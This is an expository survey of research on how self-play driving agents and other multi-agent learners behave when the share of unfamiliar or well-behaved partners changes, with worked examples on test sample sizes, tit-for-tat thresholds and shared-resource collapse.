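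An agent that always goes left is safe with probability p, where p is the share of other agents that also go left. Its safety therefore rises in a straight line with p, with no threshold. Both kinds of agent here are well-behaved in the sense that they always follow the rule they learned, so p is the share of similar agents rather than the share of well-behaved ones. Adding more well-behaved agents of the other kind lowers p and makes this agent less safe.

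Researchers first saw this failure in games. In 2019 Micah Carroll and colleagues reported that self-play agents for Overcooked, a video game in which players share a kitchen, did much worse with people than with copies of themselves. The same problem can arise in Hanabi, a card game in which players cannot see their own cards and give each other a limited number of hints. Two copies could learn to treat a hint about colour as an instruction to play the oldest card, but a stranger would not guess that meaning.

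Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) point out in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* that self-play agents have no prior reason to prefer one side of the road. Because every neighbour is a copy, they may also drive closer together than human reaction times allow. In tests on new scenes, a self-play car collided 8.9% of the time among copies and 27.3% of the time among recordings of human drivers. A penalty for departing from human driving lowered these figures to 6.4% and 14.7%. The cars had trained on only 200 scenes, which helps explain the high collision rates.

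### Thirty minutes of human driving

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) used a much faster simulator to give its agents about 140 times as much practice, equivalent to some 63 years of driving. The simulator, PufferDrive, builds nine-second scenes from real traffic that Waymo's cars recorded. It takes the road layout and the starting positions of up to 32 road users from the recording, and each agent's destination is where the real road user ended up. An agent observes its own speed and size, the nearest road users within 50 metres, and nearby lanes and road edges.

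The reward is 1 for reaching the destination, −1 for colliding or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. Cornelisse and colleagues note that an agent could earn the full reward while driving in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

To tie the agents to human habits, the researchers first trained a separate network to predict a human driver's next action from 30 minutes of driving. They then froze that network and ran self-play with an added penalty proportional to

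D = Σ τ(a) log(τ(a)/π(a)),

where the sum runs over all possible actions, τ(a) is the probability that the human model gives to action a, and π(a) is the probability that the policy gives it. D is zero when the two match, and large when the policy hardly ever does something that people often do. In the head-on game, suppose people go right 95% of the time. A policy with the same habit has a D of zero, while one that goes left 95% of the time has a D of about 2.65. Both policies would do equally well among their copies, so even a lightly weighted penalty can decide between them.

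This may be why so little data was enough. By itself, the human model completed only 37% of scenes among replayed human traffic without colliding or leaving the road, while the policy that trained with it as a guide completed 97%. Self-play taught the policy how to drive, and the human data mainly influenced which of many workable ways of driving it learned. An earlier system, *SPACeR* (2025), had tied self-play to a large model of human driving trained, according to Cornelisse and colleagues, on the whole Waymo dataset. The thirty minutes of human data used here is 0.04% of that dataset.

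Cornelisse and colleagues tested their policies in three settings. In the first, copies of the policy control every road user. In the second, the policy controls one car and all other road users repeat their recorded movements. In the third, the other vehicles follow a simple rule for keeping a safe gap to the vehicle ahead. The table gives results for the first two settings on 10,000 scenes not used in training.

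| Human data used | Collisions among copies | Collisions among replayed humans | Of which at fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| 10 minutes | 1.0% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 3 hours | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| 30 hours | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% |

The fall in at-fault collisions is well outside the margins of error, but the fall in all collisions, from 2.7% to 2.0%, is not. The remaining at-fault collisions were also milder. The share that changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph was 23.3% without human data and 2.0% with it.

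Besides adopting arbitrary conventions, the cars trained with plain self-play hurried. They finished a scene in 3.8 seconds on average, against 6.4 seconds for cars with the human penalty. Training discounts a reward by 1% for each tenth of a second before the car receives it, so arriving after 3.8 seconds is worth 68% of the full reward and arriving after 6.4 seconds is worth 53%. A designer could discourage haste with a speed penalty and no human data, but somebody has to tell the agent which side of the road people use.

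Agents trained only with recorded humans show the opposite pattern and do worse among copies of themselves. The agents that Cornelisse and colleagues trained directly against replayed traffic were at fault in 0.2% to 0.3% of replayed scenes, but in 0.8% to 1.2% of scenes among their own copies. With both training methods, agents did best in the population they had trained with.

### Replayed cars cannot brake

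A replayed car follows its recorded path whatever happens in front of it, even where a real driver would have braked. Suppose the original driver was travelling at 15 m/s with a replayed car 20 metres behind at the same speed. If the policy takes that driver's place and slows to 10 m/s, the replayed car closes the gap at 5 m/s and hits it after four seconds. The policy could avoid the collision only by matching the original driver's speed or getting out of the way.

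Cornelisse and colleagues therefore count a collision as the policy's fault only if the other vehicle is in front and the policy's car is moving towards it. This rule excludes most unavoidable rear-end collisions, but it sometimes assigns fault wrongly. A collision counts against the policy when a replayed car swerves in front of the policy's car too late for anyone to stop, but not when the policy's car cuts in front of someone and gets hit from behind.

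Collisions that were not the agent's fault rose from 0.6% to 1.3% when the researchers added 30 minutes of human data. The increase may be noise, but it could also be because slower cars spend longer in front of traffic that cannot brake.

The rule-based cars in the third setting do react to the vehicle ahead, which makes them a useful check. On the 200 scenes where paths crossed most often, agents trained by plain self-play were at fault in 4.9% of runs among replayed humans and 3.8% among rule-based cars. With 30 minutes of human data, the rates were 2.6% and 2.8%. With three hours, they were 2.8% and 3.6%. The benefit of human data is less certain in rule-based traffic than in replayed traffic.

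### Safer among aggressive drivers than cautious ones

In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) tested a plain self-play driver in eight kinds of traffic. The test scenes were the 1,000 that scored highest on a measure of interaction, and they included merges, blocked lanes and turns across oncoming traffic. One kind of traffic came from SMART, a model that imitates human driving but can react. Three others came from a network that can drive in an aggressive, normal or cautious style.

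| Surrounding traffic | Self-play driver at fault |
| --- | --- |
| Copies of itself | 0.5% |
| Aggressive style | 0.9% |
| Equal mix of the three styles | 3.1% |
| Normal style | 3.4% |
| Rule-based cars | 4.0% |
| SMART | 4.6% |
| Cautious style | 5.9% |
| Replayed humans | 21.2% |

The self-play driver was at fault more than six times as often among cautious cars as among aggressive ones. Cautious drivers are better behaved by most standards, but the self-play driver is assertive, so aggressive traffic probably moves more like the copies it trained with. This is direct evidence that replacing bad drivers with good ones can make a particular agent less safe, if that agent was trained among drivers that behave like the bad ones.

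More training did not close the gap. Distelzweig and colleagues tested the driver repeatedly during training, up to 100 billion steps. Its at-fault rate stayed near zero among copies of itself but remained about ten times as high among rule-based cars, with no steady improvement.

The 21.2% that Distelzweig and colleagues report for replayed humans is not comparable to the 2.1% that Cornelisse and colleagues report. Distelzweig and colleagues use harder scenes and a different policy, and they also blame the driver for some sideways collisions during lane changes and for any contact with a pedestrian or cyclist. On 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, their driver was at fault in 9.5% of runs among replayed humans and 0.3% among copies. Both studies find that the driver is safer among copies, but their crash rates should not be taken as estimates for real roads.

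### Counting on other drivers to give way

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained driving policies on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use them in a real car. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, they conclude that the policies relied too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation.

One test shows how such reliance can develop unnoticed. It used 63 scenes in which two copies would collide at a junction or roundabout if both kept going. One copy was on the main road and the other faced a stop line. The copies never collided, but in 59% of scenes the car on the main road gave way. When the researchers hid the stop line from the agents, the result changed in only one scene. The copies had evidently learned to settle who goes first without relying on the line. A human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait, and might not brake in time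 if it didn't.

The policies had more trouble with traffic that drove differently from them. In one test with rule-based cars, the researchers examined 56 failures. In 11%, the policy moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it. In another 14%, the policy hit a vehicle that had braked in front of it or to its side. In a different simulator, the policy sometimes pulled out to overtake while another car was approaching. Both cars stopped, and neither moved to clear the road. Some of the other failures, such as clipping the edge of the road, were unrelated to cooperation.

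The Tartu training data also provide a rare case in which good behaviour varies while similarity does not. Every driver ran the same network but had its own collision penalty, chosen at random between 0 and 1. Drivers with a penalty below 0.1, who had little reason to avoid crashing, made up 10% of the population. If drivers met at random, 19% of pairs would include at least one of them, but 49% of collisions did. On that assumption, these pairs were about four times as likely to collide as other pairs. Sisask and colleagues suggest that avoiding a collision is a joint effort, which limits what one careful driver can do to prevent it.

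### When self-play does generalise

The Tartu researchers took the idea of random penalties from Gigaflow, a self-play system that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues described in 2025. Gigaflow gives its drivers random weights for goals such as avoiding collisions, comfort and staying in lane, so a learner trains among both timid and reckless drivers. According to Sisask and colleagues, Gigaflow drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents among its own agents. It also scored 99.2% in a test among rule-based cars, where a replay of the original human driving could score at most 99.1%. Self-play can therefore produce drivers that cope with at least one kind of car they did not train with.

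The head-on game shows why training with varied partners could help. If half of an agent's practice partners always go left and half always go right, any fixed habit succeeds only 50% of the time. To do better, the agent has to watch which way the other car starts to move and respond. Some training methods apply the same idea to teams by varying their members.

But random weights vary only the priorities that the designers thought to include. A thousand drivers with different degrees of patience might all still use the same private signal to decide who goes first. *SHRED* (2026), a paper on a rival system, notes that Gigaflow's variety comes mainly from the numbers fed into one shared network. Cornelisse and colleagues count nine individually tuned terms in Gigaflow's reward. Rewards of this kind penalize driving against the direction of the lane, so agents can learn which side of the road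 to use without variety. Gigaflow's success may therefore owe as much to conventions that people wrote into the reward as to the mix of driving styles. The Tartu policies, which used similar random weights but networks a tenth of the size, scored 93.6% and 96.4% on the same test.

In *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) give more reason to doubt that random styles are enough. They took a policy that had practised with random styles for 100 billion steps and tested it on the hard scenes from Distelzweig and colleagues. Averaged over all eight kinds of traffic, it ran out of time in 23% of runs, often because it kept waiting for a gap, and caused a collision in about 4%. Another billion steps of ordinary self-play raised its overall score only from 58.5 to 58.7 out of 100.

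Wei and colleagues then used the same amount of practice differently. They went back to a point before each failure, let the policy try again in five styles from cautious to aggressive, and trained it to imitate attempts that succeeded without harming anyone else. The score rose to 66.6, with gains in all eight kinds of traffic. The gain was mostly in usefulness, since at-fault collisions fell from 3.8% to 2.6%, while ordinary self-play had reduced them to 2.2%.

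Adding human data at this late stage did not have the same effect. When Wei and colleagues adapted the human penalty for their final billion steps, the average score on the hard scenes was again 58.7. Removing a convention after 100 billion steps may be harder than preventing it from forming, though longer retraining might have worked.

### Five runs that started from the same habits

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, tested cross-play directly. Their method, NOMAD, starts with a policy that imitates human drivers in one city, then trains it through self-play on a map of another city, with a penalty for departing from the original policy. When they moved a policy from Boston to Singapore, where people drive on the other side of the road, NOMAD raised the rate at which cars reached their destinations from 42% to around 90%.

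The researchers trained five policies in separate runs and tested all 25 pairings. At the stage of training with the highest success rate, cars reached their destinations 94.3% of the time both with copies of themselves and with cars from other runs. The results at other stages were just as close. The gains from NOMAD therefore did not depend on conventions specific to one run.

This is weaker evidence about self-play in general, because all five policies started from the same imitation of human drivers and the penalty kept them close to it. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to that shared starting point and the penalty. The equivalent in the head-on game would be to start every run with an agent that already goes right 95% of the time. Two companies that start from different data might not get the same agreement between their policies. The cross-play test also measured arrivals and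 resemblance to human driving, with no separate figure for collisions.

The NOMAD policies reached their destinations less often among replayed human drivers than among copies of themselves, although they still did far better than the original policy. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to manoeuvres such as merging, which may work only if the other driver makes room. Agents can thus coordinate well with one another but less well with people, so good cross-play between automated cars can't replace a test with humans.

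### Two ends of a curve

Most of these experiments measure safety when all the other vehicles are copies and when none are, but not in between. If each collision depends on one encounter with a randomly chosen neighbour, the collision rate falls in a straight line as the share of copies rises. A plain self-play car would then collide in about 1.9% of scenes when half its neighbours are copies, based on figures from Cornelisse and colleagues. If several cars at a junction must all share a convention, most of the improvement would come only when nearly all of them are copies.

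The mix of driving styles that Distelzweig and colleagues tested is the closest available to an intermediate case. The self-play driver was at fault in 3.1% of runs with the mix, compared with an average of 3.4% across its runs with only aggressive, only normal and only cautious cars. Within the margin of error, this is the result we would expect if the fault rate changed linearly with the mix. However, none of the three styles was a copy of the driver, and testing one mix cannot rule out a threshold at another.

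Their software can already combine self-play, rule-based and replayed cars in any proportion, so someone could repeat the same scenes with 25%, 50% and 75% copies. Replayed humans would be a poor choice for the rest of the traffic because they could not react to the added copies, which would drive in places where the recorded drivers did not expect a car. Simulated drivers that imitate humans, such as SMART, can react. The self-play driver was at fault in 4.6% of runs among SMART cars and 21.2% among replayed humans, so these simulations leave its at-fault rate uncertain by a factor of more than four even in human traffic, where Waymo's cars have built up their record on real roads.

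## Training and testing agents for mixed company

The self-play drivers did best among copies of themselves because they had trained only with copies. A developer can instead train and test an agent among changing mixtures of copies and unfamiliar agents. Researchers have methods for both, mostly in games. However, they often average the results over all mixtures, which hides how performance depends on the share of copies.

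### When a copy joins the team

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of building an agent that can cooperate with unfamiliar partners without prior agreement. In the usual version, the designer controls only one agent on the team. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) extends this to teams of M agents in which the designer controls N, and N varies from one occasion to the next. In the paper's example, two companies supply a warehouse's robots, and lifting a box takes three of them. If one company supplies N of the M robots in a team, its share of the team is N/M.

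An agent that does as well as possible among strangers can fail when a copy of it joins the team. In a game from the paper, three players each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them chooses 1. Strangers choose 1 a third of the time. If the designer controls one player, the team wins with probability 4/9 whatever that player does. When it chooses 0, exactly one of the two strangers must choose 1 (2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9), and when it chooses 1, both strangers must choose 0 (2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9). Both choices win equally often in training, so the player might settle on always choosing 1. If a copy then replaces one of the strangers, both copies choose 1 and the team always loses.

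Two players that trained together can have one always choose 0 and the other always choose 1, so the team wins whenever the stranger chooses 0, which is two thirds of the time. In the experiment, agents that had trained only as the single controlled player won about 45% of rounds in that role, but only 30% when two of them played. Agents that had trained with varying N won 65% of rounds as a pair.

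### Learning to recognise teammates

The paper's training method, POAM (policy optimization with agent modelling), trains agents over repeated games with M places. At the start of each game, the program randomly picks a number N between 1 and M − 1, gives N places to the agents being trained, and fills the rest from one of five teams of unfamiliar agents. The researchers trained these teams beforehand with five different learning algorithms.

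During the game, each controlled agent has to work out what kind of teammates it has. One network compresses everything the agent has observed and done so far into a short list of numbers. A second network uses this list to predict what every other agent is observing and doing, and training adjusts both networks to reduce its prediction errors. The agent's policy chooses each action based on the agent's observations and the list, so it can act differently with different teammates. The second network needs the other agents' true observations during training, but after training each agent uses only its own.

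After the game, the algorithm makes actions more likely if they led to better results than another network predicted. That network learns from the experience of the whole team, including the strangers, but the policy learns only from what the controlled agents did.

Wang and colleagues tested POAM in a pursuit game and four battles from the video game StarCraft II. POAM ended with higher scores than the alternatives in three of the five tasks. It scored lower with strangers from new training runs than with the strangers it had trained with, although the same five algorithms had produced both groups. The researchers had also dropped tasks in which mixing separately trained teams did little harm, so the results cover tasks where conventions matter and don't measure how common such tasks are.

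The effect of adding copies depended on the training and on the task. In one comparison, agents that had trained only with N = 1 did worse as copies replaced strangers, and POAM outperformed them at every N above 1. In the full tables, the N = 1 agents also did worse among copies in a battle with ten allied soldiers, scoring 12.2 out of 20, compared with 15.9 on average in mixed teams. The self-play drivers showed the reverse pattern. But in the pursuit game the N = 1 agents scored 15.7 among copies and 9.1 in mixed teams, so training among strangers does not always make agents work badly with their copies.

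Those mixed-team figures are averages over every N from 1 to M − 1, so they do not show how an agent's score changes with N. An agent that scores 10 at every N gets the same average as one whose score rises steadily from 2 to 18, but only the first would be a sensible choice for a company that does not know how many agents it will sell.

### Better teamwork, same assumption

Later methods improved on POAM. One, from *Sequence Modeling for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), uses a single network to choose the controlled agents' actions in turn, taking the earlier choices into account, instead of having each agent decide separately. On one StarCraft task, it scored higher with all five types of teammate than a strengthened version of POAM did, and it needed less than half as much training. However, the controlled agents must pool their observations while they work, which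 may be practical for one company's warehouse robots but harder for cars that lose their radio link.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley Machine*, worked on how to divide the credit for a team's result. They objected that POAM assigns each agent a value during training without establishing that it reflects the agent's contribution. Their method uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that credits each member with the average of what it adds to every possible group of the others. In a revised version, *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the method improved POAM's scores with strangers from new training runs in every task but the largest. When the strangers came from algorithms absent from training, a variant that did not require the members' credits to add up to the team's total mostly did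 as well or better. Training also became unstable in the larger teams. The researchers attribute their wide margins of error to averaging over different values of N, which suggests that team composition still mattered a lot.

All these scores measure success at a shared task, such as winning a battle, so they are evidence about cooperation and only indirectly about safety. Wang and colleagues also define the problem so that the strangers may be clumsy or follow odd conventions but are not trying to make the team fail. An agent that identifies its teammates from their past behaviour could be easy to fool, since a saboteur can behave like a good teammate until betrayal would do the most damage. Good results in ad hoc teamwork are therefore weak evidence about populations in which the other agents are malicious.

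### Resident and visitor

Melting Pot, a set of test games from DeepMind, includes partners with conflicting interests. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) explains the need for it with the example of a self-driving car maker that does not know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority, and the share might change from day to day. Agents can practise each game without limit, but they first meet the test partners during the test.

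In resident mode, the agents under test outnumber the unfamiliar ones, and testers usually want to know whether they keep cooperating when a few outsiders are present. In visitor mode, the agents under test are the minority and often have to learn the majority's conventions. A third mode fills every place with copies of a single policy. This exposes agents that depend on a division of labour, such as one that cooks but never washes up because another agent has always done it.

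An agent that does well as a resident and badly as a visitor probably relies on its own kind's conventions. The opposite result suggests that the agent can fit in with others, but that a population of such agents cannot sustain cooperation on its own or protect it from a few outsiders. Leibo and colleagues found a related weakness in agents trained to maximise the reward of the whole group. In two of the games, these agents did about as well as selfish ones among their training partners, but scored much closer to random play in the tests. They had only learned to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them.

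A gap between visitor and resident scores is harder to interpret when the tested agents' partners change along with their share of the group. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a berry-growing game for sixteen players. In one visitor test, four tested agents that prefer red berries join twelve others that plant green ones. In a resident test, fourteen tested agents meet two others that plant either red or green. The share of tested agents rises from 25% to 87.5%, but their partners also differ, so either change could explain a difference in scores. Scores are also scaled separately for each scenario, from the worst agent to the best, so 0.6 as a visitor and 0.6 as a resident need not be equally good results.

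Melting Pot can also measure how the outsiders fare, which is closer to measuring safety. Leibo and colleagues did this only in tests where the outsiders were not outnumbered, because the other tests had too few of them to give reliable figures. Their measurements therefore don't cover the case of a few human drivers among a large automated fleet.

The same two modes now exist for language models. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, ran a contest in which agents haggled, organised strikes and agreed on which pub to visit. Some entries did moderately well at negotiation but struggled when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. A well-behaved majority would need to enforce norms against a minority that breaks the rules. The contest took place in 2024, so newer models may do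 better. Smith and colleagues note that the resident and visitor modes are special cases of mixed populations. Testing only two mixes cannot show whether the curve relating outcomes to the mix is straight, bends or jumps. Some recent work varies the partner but not the share. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) uses a two-player version of a Melting Pot mining game, so neither side can be a majority.

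### A guarantee that depends on unchanged teammates

Melting Pot reports agents' average performance, but a warehouse owner may want assurance that a robot meets a safety limit before it starts work. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) adapts a statistical method to provide that assurance. The method takes a set of candidate policies, a record of past work with the teammates and a limit on some undesirable behaviour, such as collisions. It uses the record to estimate how each policy would have behaved and calculates a cautious bound on that estimate. It discards every policy whose bound does not meet the limit and returns the most productive of the rest, or "No Solution" if none remain.

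The estimate reweights old experience. If the new policy would take some action twice as often as the old one did, records containing that action count double. Strictly, the weight should also include how much more or less likely the teammates' actions are under the new policy than under the old one. Zorzi and colleagues assume that teammates act independently of the controlled agent's choice of policy and do not change over time, so these probabilities cancel out.

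That step makes the guarantee depend on the other agents. Suppose a robot gave way to people in half of all encounters when the owner collected the data, and the new policy always gives way. If people respond by cutting in front of it, the old records no longer describe how they behave, and the bound may be wrong however many records there are. A change in the share of well-behaved teammates has the same effect. The guarantee therefore holds for the mixture of agents in the data, and the owner would need new data for a different mixture.

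The method also needs a list of possible teammate types. A wrong guess about the type is less serious, because it makes the estimate noisier without biasing it, so the method needs more data. The limit applies to average behaviour, so a policy can satisfy it and still have a rare, severe accident.

In a simple coordination game, a method that chose the policy with the best estimated reward picked one that broke the limit 10% to 25% of the time, while the Seldonian method never did. In a two-player version of blackjack, the Seldonian method needed at least 5,000 recorded games before it returned any policies. With a less cautious bound, it occasionally chose a bad policy when there were few records. The limits in these tests concerned agreement between players or the reward itself, and the teammates' true type was always on the list. The experiments therefore support the statistics, but they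 are not evidence that the assumptions hold among people.

### How to trace a safety curve

A direct test of how the share affects safety would hold everything else fixed. For example, a simulation could always contain twenty cars, since adding cars would also change the traffic. The tester puts in 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 copies of the car under test and fills the remaining places with one kind of outsider: careful drivers, careless drivers, or drivers who take advantage of anyone who gives way. This makes thirteen settings: three for each of the first four numbers, and one for twenty copies, which leaves no room for outsiders.

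Testing with several kinds of outsiders separates the effect of similarity from the effect of good behaviour. If the copies are well-behaved and the outsiders are careful strangers, every agent behaves well whatever the share of copies, so any change in the results as that share varies comes from similarity. If careless strangers then replace the careful ones while the number of copies stays the same, the difference in results comes from behaviour.

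The tester should place the cars at random in each trial, since copies that start side by side mostly meet each other. A separate series of trials can cluster the copies on purpose. The tester should also pick one copy in advance and record only that copy's conduct. Otherwise a trial with fifteen copies would have fifteen chances of a broken rule instead of one, and failures would rise with the share of copies even if each car were equally safe.

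Testers should score a car's conduct separately from the outcome. The conduct score records whether the tested car broke a rule that the tester wrote down beforehand, and the outcome score records who, if anyone, was harmed. A car that brakes abruptly for no reason may pass a rule about keeping its distance while others crash behind it. A third score should record whether the car made progress, so that it cannot pass by staying parked. In one Melting Pot kitchen scenario, Agapiou and colleagues found that an agent making random moves beat every trained agent because it stayed out of the way of competent, unfamiliar agents.

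The number of trials depends on the difference that the tester wants to detect. To tell failure rates p₁ and p₂ apart, each setting needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent trials. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the rates are really equal, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it is real. The self-play drivers' at-fault rates of 2.1% without human data and 0.7% with thirty minutes of it make a realistic example. The bracket is then 0.0275 and the squared difference 0.000196, so n is about 1,100. The tester would expect around 23 failures in one setting and 8 in the other.

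| Failure rates to tell apart | Trials per setting |
| --- | --- |
| 2.1% and 0.7% | about 1,100 |
| 0.7% and 0.35% | about 6,700 |
| 0.21% and 0.07% | about 11,200 |

Running 1,100 trials in each of thirteen settings takes 14,300 trials. At nine seconds each, these add up to only 36 hours of simulated driving, but the same test with real cars would be far harder. Comparing all five shares with one another takes ten comparisons, and keeping the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% raises the number of trials needed to about 1,900 per setting. Twenty cars in one traffic jam count as one trial because a single mistake can affect them all.

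Testing five shares is enough to find a steep section of the curve but not to tell whether it is a jump, so the tester would then test more shares within that section. Trials that each start with fresh agents can't detect hysteresis. To look for it, the tester has to lower the share of well-behaved agents within one continuing population, restore it, and check whether the old behaviour returns. Each such run counts as a single trial.

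### Partners that nobody tested

These efforts cover only the partners in the test, but agents in use will meet others. POAM's scores fell even when the unfamiliar partners differed only in coming from new training runs, and people and companies differ far more than training runs do.

Once a tester has run enough trials with each kind of partner to reveal a serious problem, the remaining budget should go to new kinds, because more trials with the same ones do not show how the agent behaves with others. If a fraction f of all kinds would make the agent fail, a tester who draws K kinds at random has a (1 − f)ᴷ chance of missing every one of them. An agent that passes with five kinds therefore lets the tester be 95% confident only that fewer than 45% of kinds would make it fail. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* used twelve kinds in one of its kitchen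 tests. Passing with twelve lowers the limit to 22%, and getting it below 5% takes 59 kinds. These figures assume that the tester draws at random from the partners the agent will really meet, but researchers usually design the test partners themselves.

A tester can also search for bad partners by training an outsider to make the agent fail. Melting Pot already trains agents on single test scenarios, but it does so to estimate the best possible score. Any failure the outsider finds is real, but an unsuccessful search may only mean that the outsider was too weak to find one.

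Neither approach covers partners who change their behaviour after the test, as the aggressive drivers in the Penn State simulator did when more of the cars around them were automated. This objection rules out certifying an agent as safe with all partners, but it is a much weaker reason not to use the test to compare two agents, or to reject one that already fails among ordinary strangers at a share it is likely to meet. A company could expand its fleet in stages and repeat the test at each stage with partners modelled on the drivers its cars have recently met.

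## Cooperation that pays only when enough others cooperate

Partners can also change their behaviour because they would do better by acting differently. Keeping a rule often puts an agent at a disadvantage while benefiting everyone else, so a well-behaved agent may do worse than its rivals until enough others keep the rule too. Until then, users and developers have a reason to switch to agents that break the rule, and agents that learn from results have a reason to break it themselves. Game theorists have calculated the share of rule-keeping agents at which this changes in some simple games, and researchers have recently looked for such a share in groups of language models.

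### When tit-for-tat beats constant defection

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator 0. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, so defecting is the higher-scoring choice no matter what share of players cooperate.

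Repetition can change this, because players can respond to earlier moves. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Suppose there is a 0.9 chance of another round after each one, so that a game lasts ten rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players then score 30 each, and two constant defectors score 10 each. When tit-for-tat meets a constant defector, it scores 0 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of 9, while the defector scores 14.

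Against a tit-for-tat player, tit-for-tat therefore scores 16 more than constant defection would (30 instead of 14). Against a defector it scores 1 less (9 instead of 10). If a share p of the population plays tit-for-tat and players meet at random, tit-for-tat does better when 16p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/17, or about 6%. If w is the chance of another round, the condition becomes

p > (1 − w)/(3w − 1).

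| Chance of another round | Average rounds | Gain against tit-for-tat | Loss against a defector | Share needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 100 | 196 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 16 | 1 | 5.9% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | No share is enough |

The loss is always 1 because a defector can exploit tit-for-tat only once, but the gain grows with the length of the game. At 0.5, tit-for-tat never does better than constant defection, and it does equally well only if everyone plays tit-for-tat.

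If players copy whichever strategies score well, this share is a tipping point. With w = 0.9, tit-for-tat spreads to everyone if it starts at a 10% share and dies out if it starts at 5%. Grim (1996) notes in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma* that a lone newcomer can't gain an advantage over a population of either kind.

The threshold also depends on the rival strategy. At w = 0.6, a player that alternates between defecting and cooperating averages 7.8 against tit-for-tat, more than the 7.5 that tit-for-tat players score with each other. Such a player could therefore invade a tit-for-tat population that resists constant defection.

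Mistakes are another problem for tit-for-tat. One accidental defection sets off a series of retaliations, and Grim cites a proof that any rate of error eventually lowers two tit-for-tat players' scores from 3 per round to 2.25, the same as two random players. He also simulated 121 strategies that all made mistakes. Near-constant defectors led at first, but an imperfect tit-for-tat had eliminated them by the 250th generation, and more forgiving strategies then replaced it. The eventual winner forgave about three defections in ten, but its share had earlier fallen below a trillionth, so it would have died out in any realistic population.

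### Staying cooperative, or being exploited

Tit-for-tat loses little to defectors because it stops cooperating with them. If defecting means breaking a safety rule, the agent protects itself by behaving less safely. When w = 0.9, a share p of the population plays tit-for-tat, and the rest always defect, a tit-for-tat player defects in a fraction 0.9(1 − p) of its rounds. That is 9% when p is 0.9 and 45% when p is 0.5. Its conduct worsens linearly as p falls, long before p reaches 1/17.

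An agent that always cooperates behaves safely whatever share of the others cooperate, but it does badly against a constant defector, which averages 50 points per game while the cooperator gets none. When cooperation breaks down, some cooperators may have given up while others kept cooperating and were exploited. An experiment that reports only the group's total score can't distinguish between the two.

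### A few meetings among friends

Axelrod and Hamilton showed in 1981 that tit-for-tat can enter a population of defectors as a cluster, whose members meet one another more often than they would by chance. At w = 0.9, defectors get 10 points from a game with one another. Members of a tiny cluster average more than that if more than one in 21 of their games are with each other.

Clustering can lower the threshold a lot. Suppose every player plays one game in ten with its own kind and the rest with random partners. At w = 0.9 the threshold disappears, since even the first few tit-for-tat players average about 11 points. At w = 0.6 the threshold falls from 50% to 22%. At w = 0.5, where no share was enough without clustering, tit-for-tat does better once its share exceeds 56%.

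A company that wants cooperative agents to spread could therefore introduce them where they will often deal with each other, instead of scattering them. Grim studied an extreme form of clustering, in which players sit on a grid, play only their neighbours and copy the most successful one. The most successful strategy there forgave two-thirds of defections, about twice the share forgiven by the most successful strategy in the simulation without a grid.

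### How many heavy users a resource can bear

When many agents share a fishery or a computer service, nobody can retaliate against one heavy user without also hurting everyone else. The outcome then depends on how much overuse the others can make up for.

*Two competing populations with a common environmental resource* (Paarporn and Nelson, 2024) models a responsible population and an irresponsible one. Members of the responsible population choose between low consumption, which restores the resource, and high consumption, which depletes it. They switch towards whichever has the higher payoff, and incentives such as subsidies can favour low consumption when the resource is scarce. Members of the irresponsible population always end up consuming heavily.

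Let θ be the rate at which the responsible population restores the resource if all its members consume little, α the rate at which it depletes the resource if they all consume heavily, and G the rate at which the irresponsible population depletes it. The resource holds steady when the fraction of low consumers in the responsible population is

x = (α + G)/(α + θ).

If G is greater than θ, the resource could survive only if x, the fraction who consume little, exceeded 1. That is impossible, so the resource collapses however responsible everyone else is. If G is smaller than θ, the resource survives only if low consumption still has a higher payoff than high consumption when the resource is nearly gone and a fraction x already consume little.

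An example with the paper's own values shows how much this second condition matters. Let α = 1 and θ = 0.75, and let a low consumer under scarcity do 3 points better than a high consumer would when dealing with a high consumer, but 0.5 points worse when dealing with another low consumer. Low consumption then pays only while x is below 6/7, which means G must stay below 0.5. If each irresponsible group extracts 0.2, the responsible population can absorb two such groups, but a third destroys the resource. The groups' extractions can be added together because *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) proved that only their total matters in this model.

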